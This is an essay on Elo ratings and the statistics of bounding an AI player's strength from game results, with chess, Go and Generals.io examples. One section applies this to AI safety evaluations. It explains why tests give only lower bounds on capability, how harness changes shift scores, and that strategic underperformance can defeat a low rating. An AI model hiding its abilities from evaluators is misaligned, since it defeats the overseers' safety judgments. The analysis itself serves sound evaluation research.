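# Using game ratings to put an upper bound on the strength of AI players

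## What a game rating measures and what an upper bound would claim

An Elo rating is a number that represents a player's strength at a game, calculated only from wins, draws and losses against other rated players. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970, and versions of it now rank football teams, online gamers, chess programs and language models.

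Most people read a rating as showing that a player is at least that good. Someone who has to decide whether an AI system is too weak to be dangerous would like to read it as an upper bound, meaning a level that the system's strength does not exceed, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. The arithmetic does not serve both readings equally well, although it looks as if it should, and the first problem is what goes into the rating.

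### From results to a number

Elo's system predicts the score between two players from the difference between their ratings. Call that difference the rating gap, D. The expected score, E, is the average number of points per game, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For the higher-rated player the usual formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Every 400 points added to the rating gap multiplies the odds, E to 1 − E, by ten. FIDE (2023) instead uses a printed table based on Elo's assumption that a player's performances follow a bell curve.

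| Rating gap | Expected score, formula | Odds | Expected score, printed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 92% |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 | 100% |

For club players, the formula and the bell curve behind the printed table are interchangeable. But when the ratings differ by 800 points, the formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in a hundred games, while the bell curve predicts about one in four hundred. The US federation switched to the formula's curve because low-rated players were doing better than the bell curve predicted. The choice of curve matters for a strong program playing weak opponents because its scores are this lopsided.

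An expected score also differs from a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. A score of 75 percent can mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws. Elo never specified how often players should draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, found that his procedure fits the odd assumption that two equal players draw half their games, whatever the game and however good they are.

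The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparing things in pairs. The model gives each player a positive strength, p for one and q for the other, and the first wins with probability p/(p + q). Defining a player's rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength gives Elo's formula. The model describes each player with a single number, so rating gaps add up. If A has odds of ten to one against B, and B has ten to one against C, then A must have a hundred to one against C. This additivity is an assumption of the model, and real players need not satisfy it. They also need not satisfy what lecture notes from the University at Buffalo call "additive invariance", by which a 200-point advantage means a 76 percent score among beginners and masters alike.

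After a game the system moves the rating in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

Here K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that for games without draws, each update is a small step towards the maximum-likelihood ratings, which are the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

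In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won all 11 of his games in some weak tournaments where his strongest opponent was rated 2250. According to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025), each win earned him 0.8 points. The rules at the time treated any rating gap above 400 as 400, for which FIDE's table gives an expected score of 0.92, and 10 × (1 − 0.92) is 0.8. Since 1 October 2025 FIDE has counted the real gap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. A win over someone 550 points lower now earns them 0.3. So Nakamura's nine points came largely from the cap and were almost no evidence of how strong he was.

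The performance rating is used to rate a single event or a program with no history. It is the rating at which the expected total score over those games equals the actual total. A player who scores 7.5 out of 10 against opponents all rated 1500 has a performance rating of about 1691, because a 75 percent score corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If the player wins all ten games, no finite rating solves the equation, since a higher one always fits slightly better. FIDE calls the gap "necessarily indeterminate" in its regulations and enters 800 by convention. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess, solves the same equation but searches only between 400 points below the weakest opponent and 400 above the strongest. Apart from a correction for colour, no model can therefore be rated more than 400 points above the best opponent it met. This limit comes from the search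 interval and would be the same for a perfect player.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that Elo's system also treats a rating from three games the same as one from three thousand. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman devised in 1995, adds a deviation to each rating, so a rating of 1500 with a deviation of 50 means a 95 percent range from 1402 to 1598. Microsoft's TrueSkill also keeps an average and an uncertainty for every player, and it extends the method to teams and to games with more than two sides. These ranges account for luck in the results but not for the possibility that the one-number model is wrong, because they assume that model.

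### No zero, and no meaning outside the pool

Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. The unit is also a convention, and FIDE's regulations describe the scale as "an arbitrary one". A rating of zero does not mean an absence of skill. *LLM CHESS* rated a program that chooses its moves at random at −122.3, after 1,000 games against each of four skill levels. Ratings also don't show improvement that every player shares equally, because the differences stay the same, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes in its analysis of classical chess.

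The rating scale can also change when the players' strength doesn't. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for everyone rated between 1000 and 2000. It affected about 350,000 players and was worth up to 400 points, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. Each player gained 40 percent of their distance from 2000, so someone rated 1500 at the end of February 2024 was rated 1700 on 1 March without having improved, and the gap to a 2000 player shrank from 500 points to 300. FIDE made the change because low-rated players had been scoring better against high-rated ones than their ratings predicted. A February claim that a program was "no stronger than 1500" would have had to be restated as "no stronger than 1700" in March.

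A rating scale is determined by its pool, the players whose results against one another produced the ratings. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan was rated 2366 by FIDE and 2473 by the US federation. Chess programs reach 3500 and more on lists built from games between programs, but those ratings do not convert into FIDE ratings. If players from two pools never play each other, every rating in one pool could be raised by any amount without contradicting any result, so the gap between members of different pools is undefined. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, gives an example from American football in Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024). The Buffalo Bills had an Elo rating of 1658, which would put them in class B in US chess but does not mean they play football at a class B level. A gap between two ratings, however, means the same thing in both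 sports. The Bills were rated 260 points above the New England Patriots, so they had the same chances as a chess player facing someone rated 260 points lower, about 82 percent.

### What "no stronger than 2000" might mean

Suppose a chess program has played hundreds of games and its testers conclude that it is no stronger than 2000. They might mean any of three things.

On the modest reading, an upper bound of 2000 means that the program scores no better than a 2000-rated player would against the opponents it met, under the conditions of those games. Ordinary statistics can support this claim, given enough games with the same version of the program, the same time limits and a fair choice of openings. A program that takes 40 percent of the points from a 2000-rated opponent over a thousand games does not have a true score of 60 percent against that opponent, because its losses rule out such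 high values. The claim is harder to support when the opponents hardly ever take a point, because the upper confidence limit on the program's rating then rises very fast.

A much bolder claim is that the program will do no better than a 2000-rated player against any opponent, including players nobody has built yet. No list of games can establish this by itself, because every list leaves out some opponents. The testers need either good evidence that rating gaps add up across very different kinds of player, or an argument that covers all opponents at once, as when the rules of the game limit what even perfect play can achieve.

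*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of how badly the step from the modest reading to the bold one can go. Its experiments used Stockfish, a leading chess program that can play at reduced strength, with an Elo label for each setting. The 2500 setting scored 93.8 percent in direct play against the 2000 setting, but it did worse than the 2000 setting against the lowest setting. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest setting, while the 2500 setting won 369 of 400, drew 13 and lost 18, for 93.9 percent. Judged only by those games, the 2500 setting would be the weaker of the two.

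The labels were no better as measurements. The 2500 setting was labeled 1,150 rating points above the lowest one, so it should have dropped about half a point in 400 games against it. It dropped 24.5 points, which corresponds to a gap of 474 rating points. The experimenters could not identify the cause. One possibility is that the random moves Stockfish plays to weaken itself do more damage in long games, and the games at 2500 were much longer. A program that blunders on purpose is an unusual player, so ordinary players may not deviate this much from their ratings. Still, an upper bound on the 2500 setting based only on its games against the weak opponent would have been wrong by hundreds of points.

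The third possible meaning concerns the program's ability, either what it could do with more time, other tools or further training, or what its chess implies about planning in general. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so even the definition covers more than observed results. Evidence for this kind of upper bound would have to include tests under the other conditions, along with reasons to think that the system was trying and that nobody else could get better performance from it. For abilities outside the game, it would also have to include a demonstrated link between the game and those abilities, which a rating does not provide.

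Test conditions can change a score a great deal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security benchmark on which the language model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one class of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a different harness (the prompts and tools it works with), and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. If we treat the benchmark as an opponent, the move from 5 to 71 percent is a gain of about 670 rating points, with no change to the model.

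A rating is also an average, which may be the wrong quantity. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a system's average performance from the best it can achieve. Measuring the average takes large samples, while a few well-supported attempts may reveal the best, with people stepping in when the system hits an irrelevant obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. The paper calls the best achievable result an "upper bound", but these attempts give a lower bound in the ordinary sense, because the system might do more with better help.

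### Who needs the upper bound

A convincing demonstration is enough to establish a lower bound, because it shows that something can happen. If a program regularly beats masters, it has that ability even if it later loses. An upper bound is a claim that something will not happen in any of the cases it covers, so it is only as strong as the argument about the cases nobody tested. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it "a commonplace" of AI evaluation that tests bound capability only from below. That is about right for claims about ability, but too strong for the modest reading above, because testing can bound a fixed program's score against a fixed opponent from both sides.

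Many decisions need only a lower bound. A club looking for a strong training partner wants to know that a program plays at 2200 or better, and would be happy if it played at 2600. The organiser of a tournament section with cash prizes for players under 1200 needs an upper bound, because an entrant who is secretly much stronger ruins the event. A low rating is poor protection, since people can lose on purpose. The US federation therefore uses rating floors. If a player's rating peaked at 1464, it can never fall below 1200, however many games he loses. The federation cannot measure the most a player is capable of, so it stops his rating from falling far below its peak.

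People making safety decisions about AI systems often face the organiser's problem. Barnett and Thiergart describe the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. One common premise is that if a model has not shown a capability in testing, it probably cannot do harm with it. This premise treats the tested level as an upper bound on the model's ability. If the true ability is higher, the argument fails and a dangerous system may be judged safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish such a bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a system can do.

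They do allow that a weaker claim is sometimes enough. If the worry is human misuse, testers only need to get more out of the system than any attacker could, even if they don't find its limit. In principle they can do this, for instance by working with versions without safety training or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. Testers lose most of this advantage if the model's weights leak, and they may never have had it over a well-funded state. The advantage doesn't help if the worry is a system that acts on its own account, because the system might use abilities that its testers never found.

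## What wins over weaker opponents can and cannot show

Games against a weaker player can put an upper bound on a program only through the points that the weaker player takes. If a 2000-rated player really wins one game in ten, Elo's model rules out a program rated 3000, which would lose far less often. Call the weaker player the observer, and let D be the program's rating minus the observer's. If the observer's expected score is at least q, rearranging Elo's formula gives

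D ≤ 400 × log10((1 − q)/q)

The fraction (1 − q)/q is the odds against the observer. If the observer's true score is 10 percent, those odds are nine to one, and 400 × log10(9) is 382, so the program is at most 382 points stronger.

| Observer's true score | Greatest possible rating gap | Program's highest rating if the observer is 2800 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 191 | 2991 |
| 10% | 382 | 3182 |
| 5% | 512 | 3312 |
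| 1% | 798 | 3598 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 4000 |

Once the weaker player's score is small, halving it raises the bound by about 120 points. The bound grows without limit as the score approaches zero.

### One draw in fifty

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, applied this reasoning to the strongest possible opponent. He supposed that a 2800-rated player, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against it. Even if Kramnik lost the other 49, he would score half a point out of fifty, or 0.01. The odds against him would be 99 to 1, so the rating gap would be at most 798 points and the opponent's rating could not exceed about 3598. Regan offered this argument as a plausibility check on a separate calculation, based on the quality of players' moves, which put perfect play just under 3600.

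The argument is attractive because nobody has to build a perfect player or know how one would play. It relies only on Regan's guess that Kramnik, a human grandmaster, could draw one game in fifty against perfect play. Kramnik has never played such a match. If the true figure were one in five hundred, the bound would rise to about 4000.

The bound also depends on the curve used to convert scores into rating gaps. Under the bell curve that Elo originally assumed, a score of 1 percent corresponds to a gap of about 660 points, so the same draw would cap the opponent near 3460. The formula's curve gives a more cautious bound, and the US federation's experience with low-rated players also favours it. Extending the bound to the program's results against other players requires additivity. A bound that held against every opponent would require knowing the score Kramnik could keep against an opponent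 designed to beat him.

### When the true score is unknown

Testers never know an observer's true score. They have a match result, and a short match can differ a lot from the long-run average.

Suppose a program wins 100 games out of 100. No finite rating fits a perfect score best, because a larger rating gap always makes such a score more likely. A program 607 points ahead of its opponents has a 5 percent chance of winning every game, so a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the gap is at least 607 points. The chance rises to 73 percent at a gap of 1,000 points and 99.9 percent at 2,000. The result is consistent with a gap of 2,000 points or even 20,000, so it gives a lower bound on the program's rating but no upper bound.

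Now suppose the program loses one of the 100 games. The best estimate of the gap becomes 798 points, and the loss makes it possible to calculate an upper limit. The one-sided 95 percent limits are 524 and 1,316 points. If the gap were 1,316 points, the observer would have only a 5 percent chance of winning at least one game. If it were 524 points, the chance of winning no more than one would also be 5 percent. The upper limit is nearly twice as far from the estimate as the lower one.

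| Program's losses in 100 games | Best estimate of the gap | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 607 | none |
| 1 | 798 | 524 | 1,316 |
| 5 | 512 | 377 | 677 |
| 10 | 382 | 283 | 493 |

If Kramnik actually played the match in Regan's example, one draw in fifty games would be weak evidence that he draws one in fifty in the long run. By the same calculation, at 95 percent confidence, his draw rate could be as low as one in a thousand, and the upper limit on his opponent's rating would be about 4116 instead of 3598. To bring the limit down to about 3630, he would need something like 100 draws in 5,000 games. Regan remarks that a professional might play 50 games in a year and call that a lot, so at that rate the match would take a century.

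Draws help the tester set an upper bound because each one gives the weaker player half a point. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero therefore scored 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. Even if we count only the draws toward Stockfish's score and allow for sampling error, the lead was at most about 130 points under the conditions of that match. An unbeaten record can therefore support a tight upper bound if it includes many draws.

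A clean sweep by the opponent is also useful. If a program loses 100 games out of 100 to a 2600-rated player, it is at least 607 points weaker, so its rating is at most 1993, with 95 percent confidence. This result gives no lower bound. Testers who can find an opponent that beats the program can easily get an upper bound, at least for games against that opponent. They have to rely on rare losses to weaker players only when no stronger player is available, which is usually the case with the best programs.

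### How many games a distant observer needs

A tester learns most from a game that either player could win. If p is the observer's chance of winning and there are no draws, the information that each game provides about the rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as the game becomes one-sided. After n games the standard error of the estimated gap, in rating points, is approximately

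174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. A tester can find the number of games needed for a standard error of 50 points by solving for n.

| True rating gap | Games for a standard error of 50 points | Observer wins expected in those games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 24 |
| 400 | 146 | 13 |
| 800 | 1,230 | 12 |
| 1,200 | 12,100 | 12 |

When the rating gap is large, estimating it with a standard error of 50 points takes about a dozen upsets. Every additional 400 points makes upsets about ten times rarer, so the match has to be about ten times longer. Even then, the 95 percent range is nearly 200 points wide.

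The same number of games measures a large rating gap less precisely than a small one. In one match reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, won 246 of 400 games against a rival program. This puts it 81 rating points ahead, with a margin of error of 36 points (two standard errors). If the true gap were 800 points, the margin over 400 games would be about 175 points, and the estimate would depend on the roughly four games the weaker program won.

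Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, compared two players far apart in strength, which takes many games. They took a recent KataGo network, made it choose moves without looking ahead, and played it against an older network that searched 1,600 positions per move. The network without search won 27 of 3,200 games. They estimated the gap at about 823 points, and Elo's formula gives 828. The one-sided 95 percent limits are about 772 and 889, so 3,200 games were enough to estimate the gap to within about 60 points.

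Some published gaps are far too large to check this way. Wang and colleagues use a gap of 1,868 points between a version of AlphaZero and Pachi, an older Go program, and warn that the exact value is unreliable. With that gap, Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, so reducing the standard error to 50 points would take more than half a million games. Estimating a gap that large requires games against players of intermediate strength.

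### Twenty straight wins and 201 losses

ELF OpenGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing itself. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested an early version in five games against each of four professionals, who were ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The program won all 20 games, under conditions that favoured the humans. It had 50 seconds per move on a single graphics processor and did not compute during its opponents' turns, while the professionals had no time limit and were offered a significant bonus for winning. A typical game took three to four hours, and the longest took more than six.

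Wang and colleagues calculate that the record supports a win rate of at least 83.16 percent, or a lead of about 277 points over such opponents. They call this a 95 percent lower limit, but it is the lower end of a two-sided interval. The one-sided rule used for the 100-game matches above gives 86 percent and about 317 points. Both calculations treat the four professionals as one opponent. Five straight wins against any one of them are enough to establish a lead of only about 34 points over that player.

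Neither version of the calculation puts an upper limit on the rating. To rate ELF OpenGo, Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the strongest living human at least 90 percent of the time. The top human rating was then 3845, so they rated the program at "4245+", and they acknowledged in a footnote that the statistics did not entirely justify the assumption. The plus sign is needed because a 20–0 record fits a rating of 6000 slightly better than it fits 4245.

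In several of the games, the program's estimate of its winning chances suddenly dropped. Tian and colleagues attribute the drops to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders, which are long forced sequences of captures. The professionals gained an advantage each time but failed to hold it, so the program still won and the result does not show these signs of weakness.

Another record of the same version of ELF OpenGo does support an upper limit. Tian and colleagues also played it against LeelaZero, then the strongest open-source Go program, and it won 980 games and lost 18. They estimated the rating difference at about 700 points. With 18 losses, the one-sided limits on that difference are about 625 and 770 points. LeelaZero was a useful opponent because it was strong enough to win occasionally and could play a thousand games, which no professional would agree to do.

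Games against humans can also support an upper limit, if the humans win often enough. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players build up armies on a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran an agent on the game's public ladder for two months without changing its network. It finished first in all ten weekly standings, but it lost 201 of its 1,147 rated games and won the rest.

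Straka and colleagues report lower limits on the agent's win rate because they want to show that it is superhuman. The same counts also give upper limits. The last two columns here are in Elo points, not the ladder's own rating scale, and are calculated as if each group of human players were a single opponent.

| Opponents' ladder rating | Games | Agent's wins | Estimated gap | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
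| 100 and above | 158 | 110 | 144 | 197 |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 238 | 279 |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 291 | 347 |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 353 | 405 |

Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player in the game's history, won 67 of 256 games against the agent. That result puts the agent about 180 rating points ahead of Mithraaaa and also sets an upper bound on the lead of about 223 points, with 95 percent confidence.

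Unlike ELF OpenGo's record, this one includes 201 losses, which make it possible to set an upper limit on the agent's strength. If the agent had won all 1,147 games, the result would show a lead of at least 1,033 points over its opponents but, despite the number of games, would set no upper limit.

Straka and colleagues also estimated how highly rated an opponent would have to be to win half of its games against the agent. Using all the games against humans, they estimated a rating of 132 on the ladder's scale, with a 95 percent range from 120 to 151. Using only the opponents rated 90 or above, they got 123, with a range from 108 to 217. Both estimates are extrapolations, because no human in the weekly standings was rated above 108. The fit assumes that one smooth curve relates an opponent's rating to the agent's results. Including the weaker players lowers the upper limit from 217 to 151,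 but this narrower range is justified only if the curve continues unchanged above the best humans, so a cautious tester would quote the wider one.

The agent's own rating is a poor way to state the bound because it depends on the value of K. When Straka and colleagues recomputed Elo ratings from the 173,776 ladder games of those two months, the agent came out at 2003 with K set to 10 and at 2305 with K set to 40, so the claim that it was "no stronger than 2100" would hold only with the lower K. Its lead over the next player was nearly the same in both cases, at 154 and 156 points.

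These limits can depend on a single loss. In a separate series of 23 games, the agent beat zero v3, an older learned program, 22 times. Straka and colleagues attribute the one loss to a connection failure on their side. If we count that loss, the agent is at most about 1,060 points stronger than zero v3. If we leave it out, the agent won every game, so the results give no upper limit.

This problem gets worse as the observer gets weaker, because genuine upsets become rarer while accidents stay as common. A program that plays perfectly but crashes in 1 percent of its games can score at most 99 percent against anyone, so its estimated lead over a complete beginner would never settle above 798 points. Playing more games would shrink the error around that figure and make a false conclusion about the program's skill look more certain. The random moves of Stockfish's 2500 setting may have had a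 similar effect in its games against the lowest setting. A tester who wants to use rare losses as evidence should find out why the program lost each game.

### Putting a number on a perfect score

Rating systems often have to give a number to a player who won every game. FIDE conventionally adds 800 points to the opponents' average rating, whether the player won one game or eleven. *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (Ismail, 2023) proposes a method that accounts for the length of the streak.

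For an ordinary score, Ismail's method finds the win probability that makes the player's exact score most likely. He proves that this gives the usual performance rating. For a perfect score, the likelihood keeps rising with the player's strength, so he uses the rating at which the player has a 75 percent chance of winning all the games. For n straight wins, this requires a win probability of 0.75^(1/n) per game. Against opponents with an average rating of 2700, a perfect score gives a rating of 2891 after one game, 3099 after three, and 3191 after five. FIDE's rule gives 3500 in each case.

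This is a sensible way to compare streaks. Ismail calculates a rating of 3441 for Bobby Fischer's 20 consecutive wins in 1970 and 1971, against opponents averaging 2705. Wilhelm Steinitz's 25 wins between 1873 and 1882 get a lower rating, 3356, because his opponents were weaker. But how high these ratings are depends on the threshold. Fischer's streak would get a rating of about 3286 with a threshold of 0.5, and about 3741 with 0.95.

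Ismail's paper inadvertently shows how the choice of threshold changes the rating. For a player who loses both of two games against 2700-rated opponents, his table gives a rating of 2376, while his text gives about 2547. The table's figure follows from his threshold of 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 would produce the figure in the text.

Ismail's method is closely related to the lower limits calculated earlier. The ordinary 95 percent lower limit is the rating at which a sweep has a 5 percent chance. By the same reasoning, Ismail's rating is a lower limit with only 25 percent confidence. The lower confidence makes it higher than the usual limit, but it gives no reason to think that the player isn't even stronger. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins would put it 736 points above its opponents by this method, the same margin Fischer gets for his 20.

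The rating for a winning streak isn't a safe estimate of the player's actual level either, because whoever picks out the streak stops before the first game the player failed to win. Fischer's streak included games from the 1971 Candidates matches. He scored 18.5 out of 21 in those matches, and his performance rating was 3088 by both the usual method and Ismail's, 353 points below the rating for the streak.

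In later work, Ismail calls the method the Complete Performance Rating and adds a maximum. *Performance Rating Equilibrium* (Ismail, 2024) proves that there is a set of ratings that would predict every player's score in a tournament exactly. For the proof, Ismail caps each rating at the largest total of opponents' ratings that any player faced. In a nine-round tournament where those opponents average 2700, the cap would be 24,300. The proof would work with any positive cap, so this upper bound is a mathematical convenience and gives no information about anyone's strength.

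Bayesian rating systems have another way to get a finite estimate when a player wins every game. They start with a prior, which is a distribution of how strong the player might be before any games, and adjust it to fit the results. The estimate stays finite because the prior gives very little weight to enormous rating gaps. Suppose the prior for the gap is a bell curve centred on zero. After 20 straight wins, the most probable gap is about 406 points if the prior's standard deviation is 200, about 592 if it is 400, and about 787 if it is 800, so the choice of prior can change the estimate by almost 400 points.

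The system will also report an upper limit, but a clean sweep contributes almost nothing to it. The chance of 20 straight wins is 94 percent if the true gap is 1,000 points and 99.98 percent if it is 2,000. The sweep therefore changes the relative odds of these two gaps by less than 7 percent, and the system's estimate of which is more likely comes almost entirely from the prior. A tester may have good grounds for a particular prior, such as the measured strength of earlier versions of the program. Those grounds are then the evidence for the upper bound, and the tester has to defend them separately from the wins.

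Generals.io uses OpenSkill, a Bayesian rating system in the same family as TrueSkill. The ladder displays each player's average minus three times the uncertainty, so the displayed rating is a cautious lower estimate that tends to rise as a player completes more games. Adding three times the uncertainty instead would give an upper estimate, but it would depend on the model's assumptions about uncertainty. Straka and colleagues show how much these assumptions matter, even for an agent with more than a thousand games. Under their standard model, the chance that the agent was stronger than all 571 players with at least 100 games was between 97.7 and 99.3 percent. When they let each player's uncertainty grow during periods without games, the chance fell to between 65.4 and 72.2 percent with the same game results.

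## Linking distant players through intermediate opponents

Testers usually measure a very large rating gap with a rating ladder, a series of players each somewhat stronger than the last. Only neighbours play each other, which avoids lopsided matches. Rating differences are additive, so if the second player is 200 points above the first and the third is 200 above the second, the third is 400 above the first. Testers add the gaps in this way up to the program at the top.

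A ladder of intermediate opponents takes fewer games than a direct match because each pairing is close enough to produce plenty of upsets. Suppose the true gap between the two distant players is 1,200 points and the testers want to estimate it with a standard error of 50 points.

| Ladder | Games per link | Games in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link of 1,200 points | 12,100 | 12,100 |
| 2 links of 600 | 810 | 1,620 |
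| 3 links of 400 | 440 | 1,310 |
| 6 links of 200 | 400 | 2,380 |
| 12 links of 100 | 630 | 7,540 |

Measuring a 1,200-point gap through three links of 400 points takes about a ninth of the games that a direct match needs for the same precision. Very short links waste games, because each link adds its own error to the total.

Random errors in separate matches partly cancel, since some links come out too high and others too low. The standard error of the total rating difference is the square root of the sum of the links' squared standard errors. If ten links each have a standard error of 20 points, the total has a standard error of about 63 points. Playing four times as many games in each match halves that error.

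Systematic errors add up across links rather than cancelling. If something about the matches makes each measured rating gap 20 points too small, the total across ten links will be 200 points too small, and playing more games won't fix it. Underestimating the total is the dangerous direction for an upper bound, because the program at the top is then stronger than its calculated rating.

### Two narrow wins and a rout

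*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which player A beats player B in 55 percent of their games, B beats player C in 52 percent, and A beats C in 90 percent.

| Match | First player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 35 |
| B against C | 52% | 14 |
| A against C, summing the two links | 57% | 49 |
| A against C, direct result | 90% | 382 |

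A tester who played 1,000 games on each link and none between A and C would calculate with 95 percent confidence that A is at most 74 points stronger than C. With 100,000 games on each link, the limit would fall to 51 points. The direct gap is 382 points, so both limits are too low, and the extra games would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Players like these could easily exist. B might play cautiously and keep every game close, while C has a weakness that A knows how to exploit and B doesn't.

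Most rating lists fit all the games at once instead of adding up a single chain. If A, B and C play each other equally often, Elo's model fits best with A about 221 points above C, which predicts a score of 78 percent. Lanctot and colleagues then add copies of B to the pool. With ten copies, most of the games make A and C look alike, so the model places A less than 100 points above C and predicts about 63 percent, even though A and C play exactly as they did before.

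When the matches leave only one route between two players, as on a ladder, the fitted rating gap between them is exactly the sum of the gaps between neighbouring players along that route. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when additivity fails, so that the sums along different routes disagree, at least two ways of pairing the same players lead to different final ratings.

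They also prove that for any fixed pairing scheme that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings that the system has no tendency to change. The ratings therefore settle whether or not the model is true, so a tester can't take their stability as evidence that rating gaps can be added across intermediate opponents.

### Failed additivity without a cycle

Rock, paper and scissors form a cycle, which makes the game intransitive. Elo has to give all three the same rating, so it predicts 50 percent for every match. The example of A, B and C contains no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. Additivity still fails, because the rating gap implied by A's results against C differs from the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

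The three players even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a strict condition under which a better player scores at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. This condition guarantees that A scores at least 55 percent against C, but it allows any score up to 100 percent. A ranking without cycles therefore gives a lower bound on the gap between A and C but no upper bound.

The sum can also be far too large. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a champion who narrowly beats everyone and a runner-up who easily beats the third player. Suppose the champion scores 55 percent against each of the others, and the runner-up scores 95 percent against the third player. Adding the gaps through the runner-up puts the champion 546 points above the third player, but the direct gap is 35. If all three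 play equally often, Elo rates the runner-up about 77 points above the champion, even though the champion has the better score in their games.

Stockfish's reduced-strength settings behaved similarly. A ladder through the 2000 setting would put the 2500 setting at least about 1,200 points above the lowest one, while their direct games implied a gap of 474. Summed gaps tend to be too large in human chess too, since FIDE found that low-rated players did better against high-rated ones than the ratings predicted. A summed gap that is too large makes the upper bound higher than necessary, but the bound still holds. With an unfamiliar program, however, a tester can't assume that the summed gap will be too large rather than too small.

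In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show how to measure how badly additivity fails. They convert every win rate into the logarithm of its odds, which is a rating gap in different units, and average each player's gaps over all opponents. These averages form the transitive component, the part of the results that one number per player can express, and the rest is the cyclic component. They prove that Elo's formula can reproduce all the win rates only if the gaps around every triangle of players sum to zero.

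The point differences from A to B, B to C, and C back to A add up to 35 + 14 − 382 = −333. Each of the three matches therefore differs by 111 points from what the averages predict. The name "cyclic component" is a little misleading here, because the component can be large even when no players beat each other in a cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Elo to published results for the Go program Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Earlier work had found a real cycle among three of these programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, scored 70 percent against a version with a policy network, which proposes moves. The policy version won essentially all its games against Zen, and Zen scored 60 percent against the value version. A tester who compared Zen and the value version only through their results against the policy version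 would place the value version far above Zen, although it was about 70 Elo points weaker than Zen in direct play.

Elo's fitted ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two extra numbers to describe its cyclic behaviour. The revised system predicted all three winners, and its overall error across the eight programs was 0.35, compared with 0.85 for Elo. However, eight programs have only 28 pairings, which a system with three numbers for each program can easily fit, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the new system than the cycle is against Elo.

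### Cycles along the skill range

A tester might hope to keep the ladder away from the parts of a game where cycles are common. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of styles that beat one another in circles. The top is narrow among players who lose to everyone, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play.

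The researchers tested the idea on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far each player looked ahead and which random choices it made. They added some players that tried to lose, and they estimated the result of every pairing.

To measure the width, they looked for a mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, and made its members the top group. They then removed this group and repeated the search among the remaining players until none were left. A large group means that many styles are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In all nine games, the groups were largest among players of middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest. In Blotto, which theorists study but few people play for fun, the groups kept growing towards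 the top.

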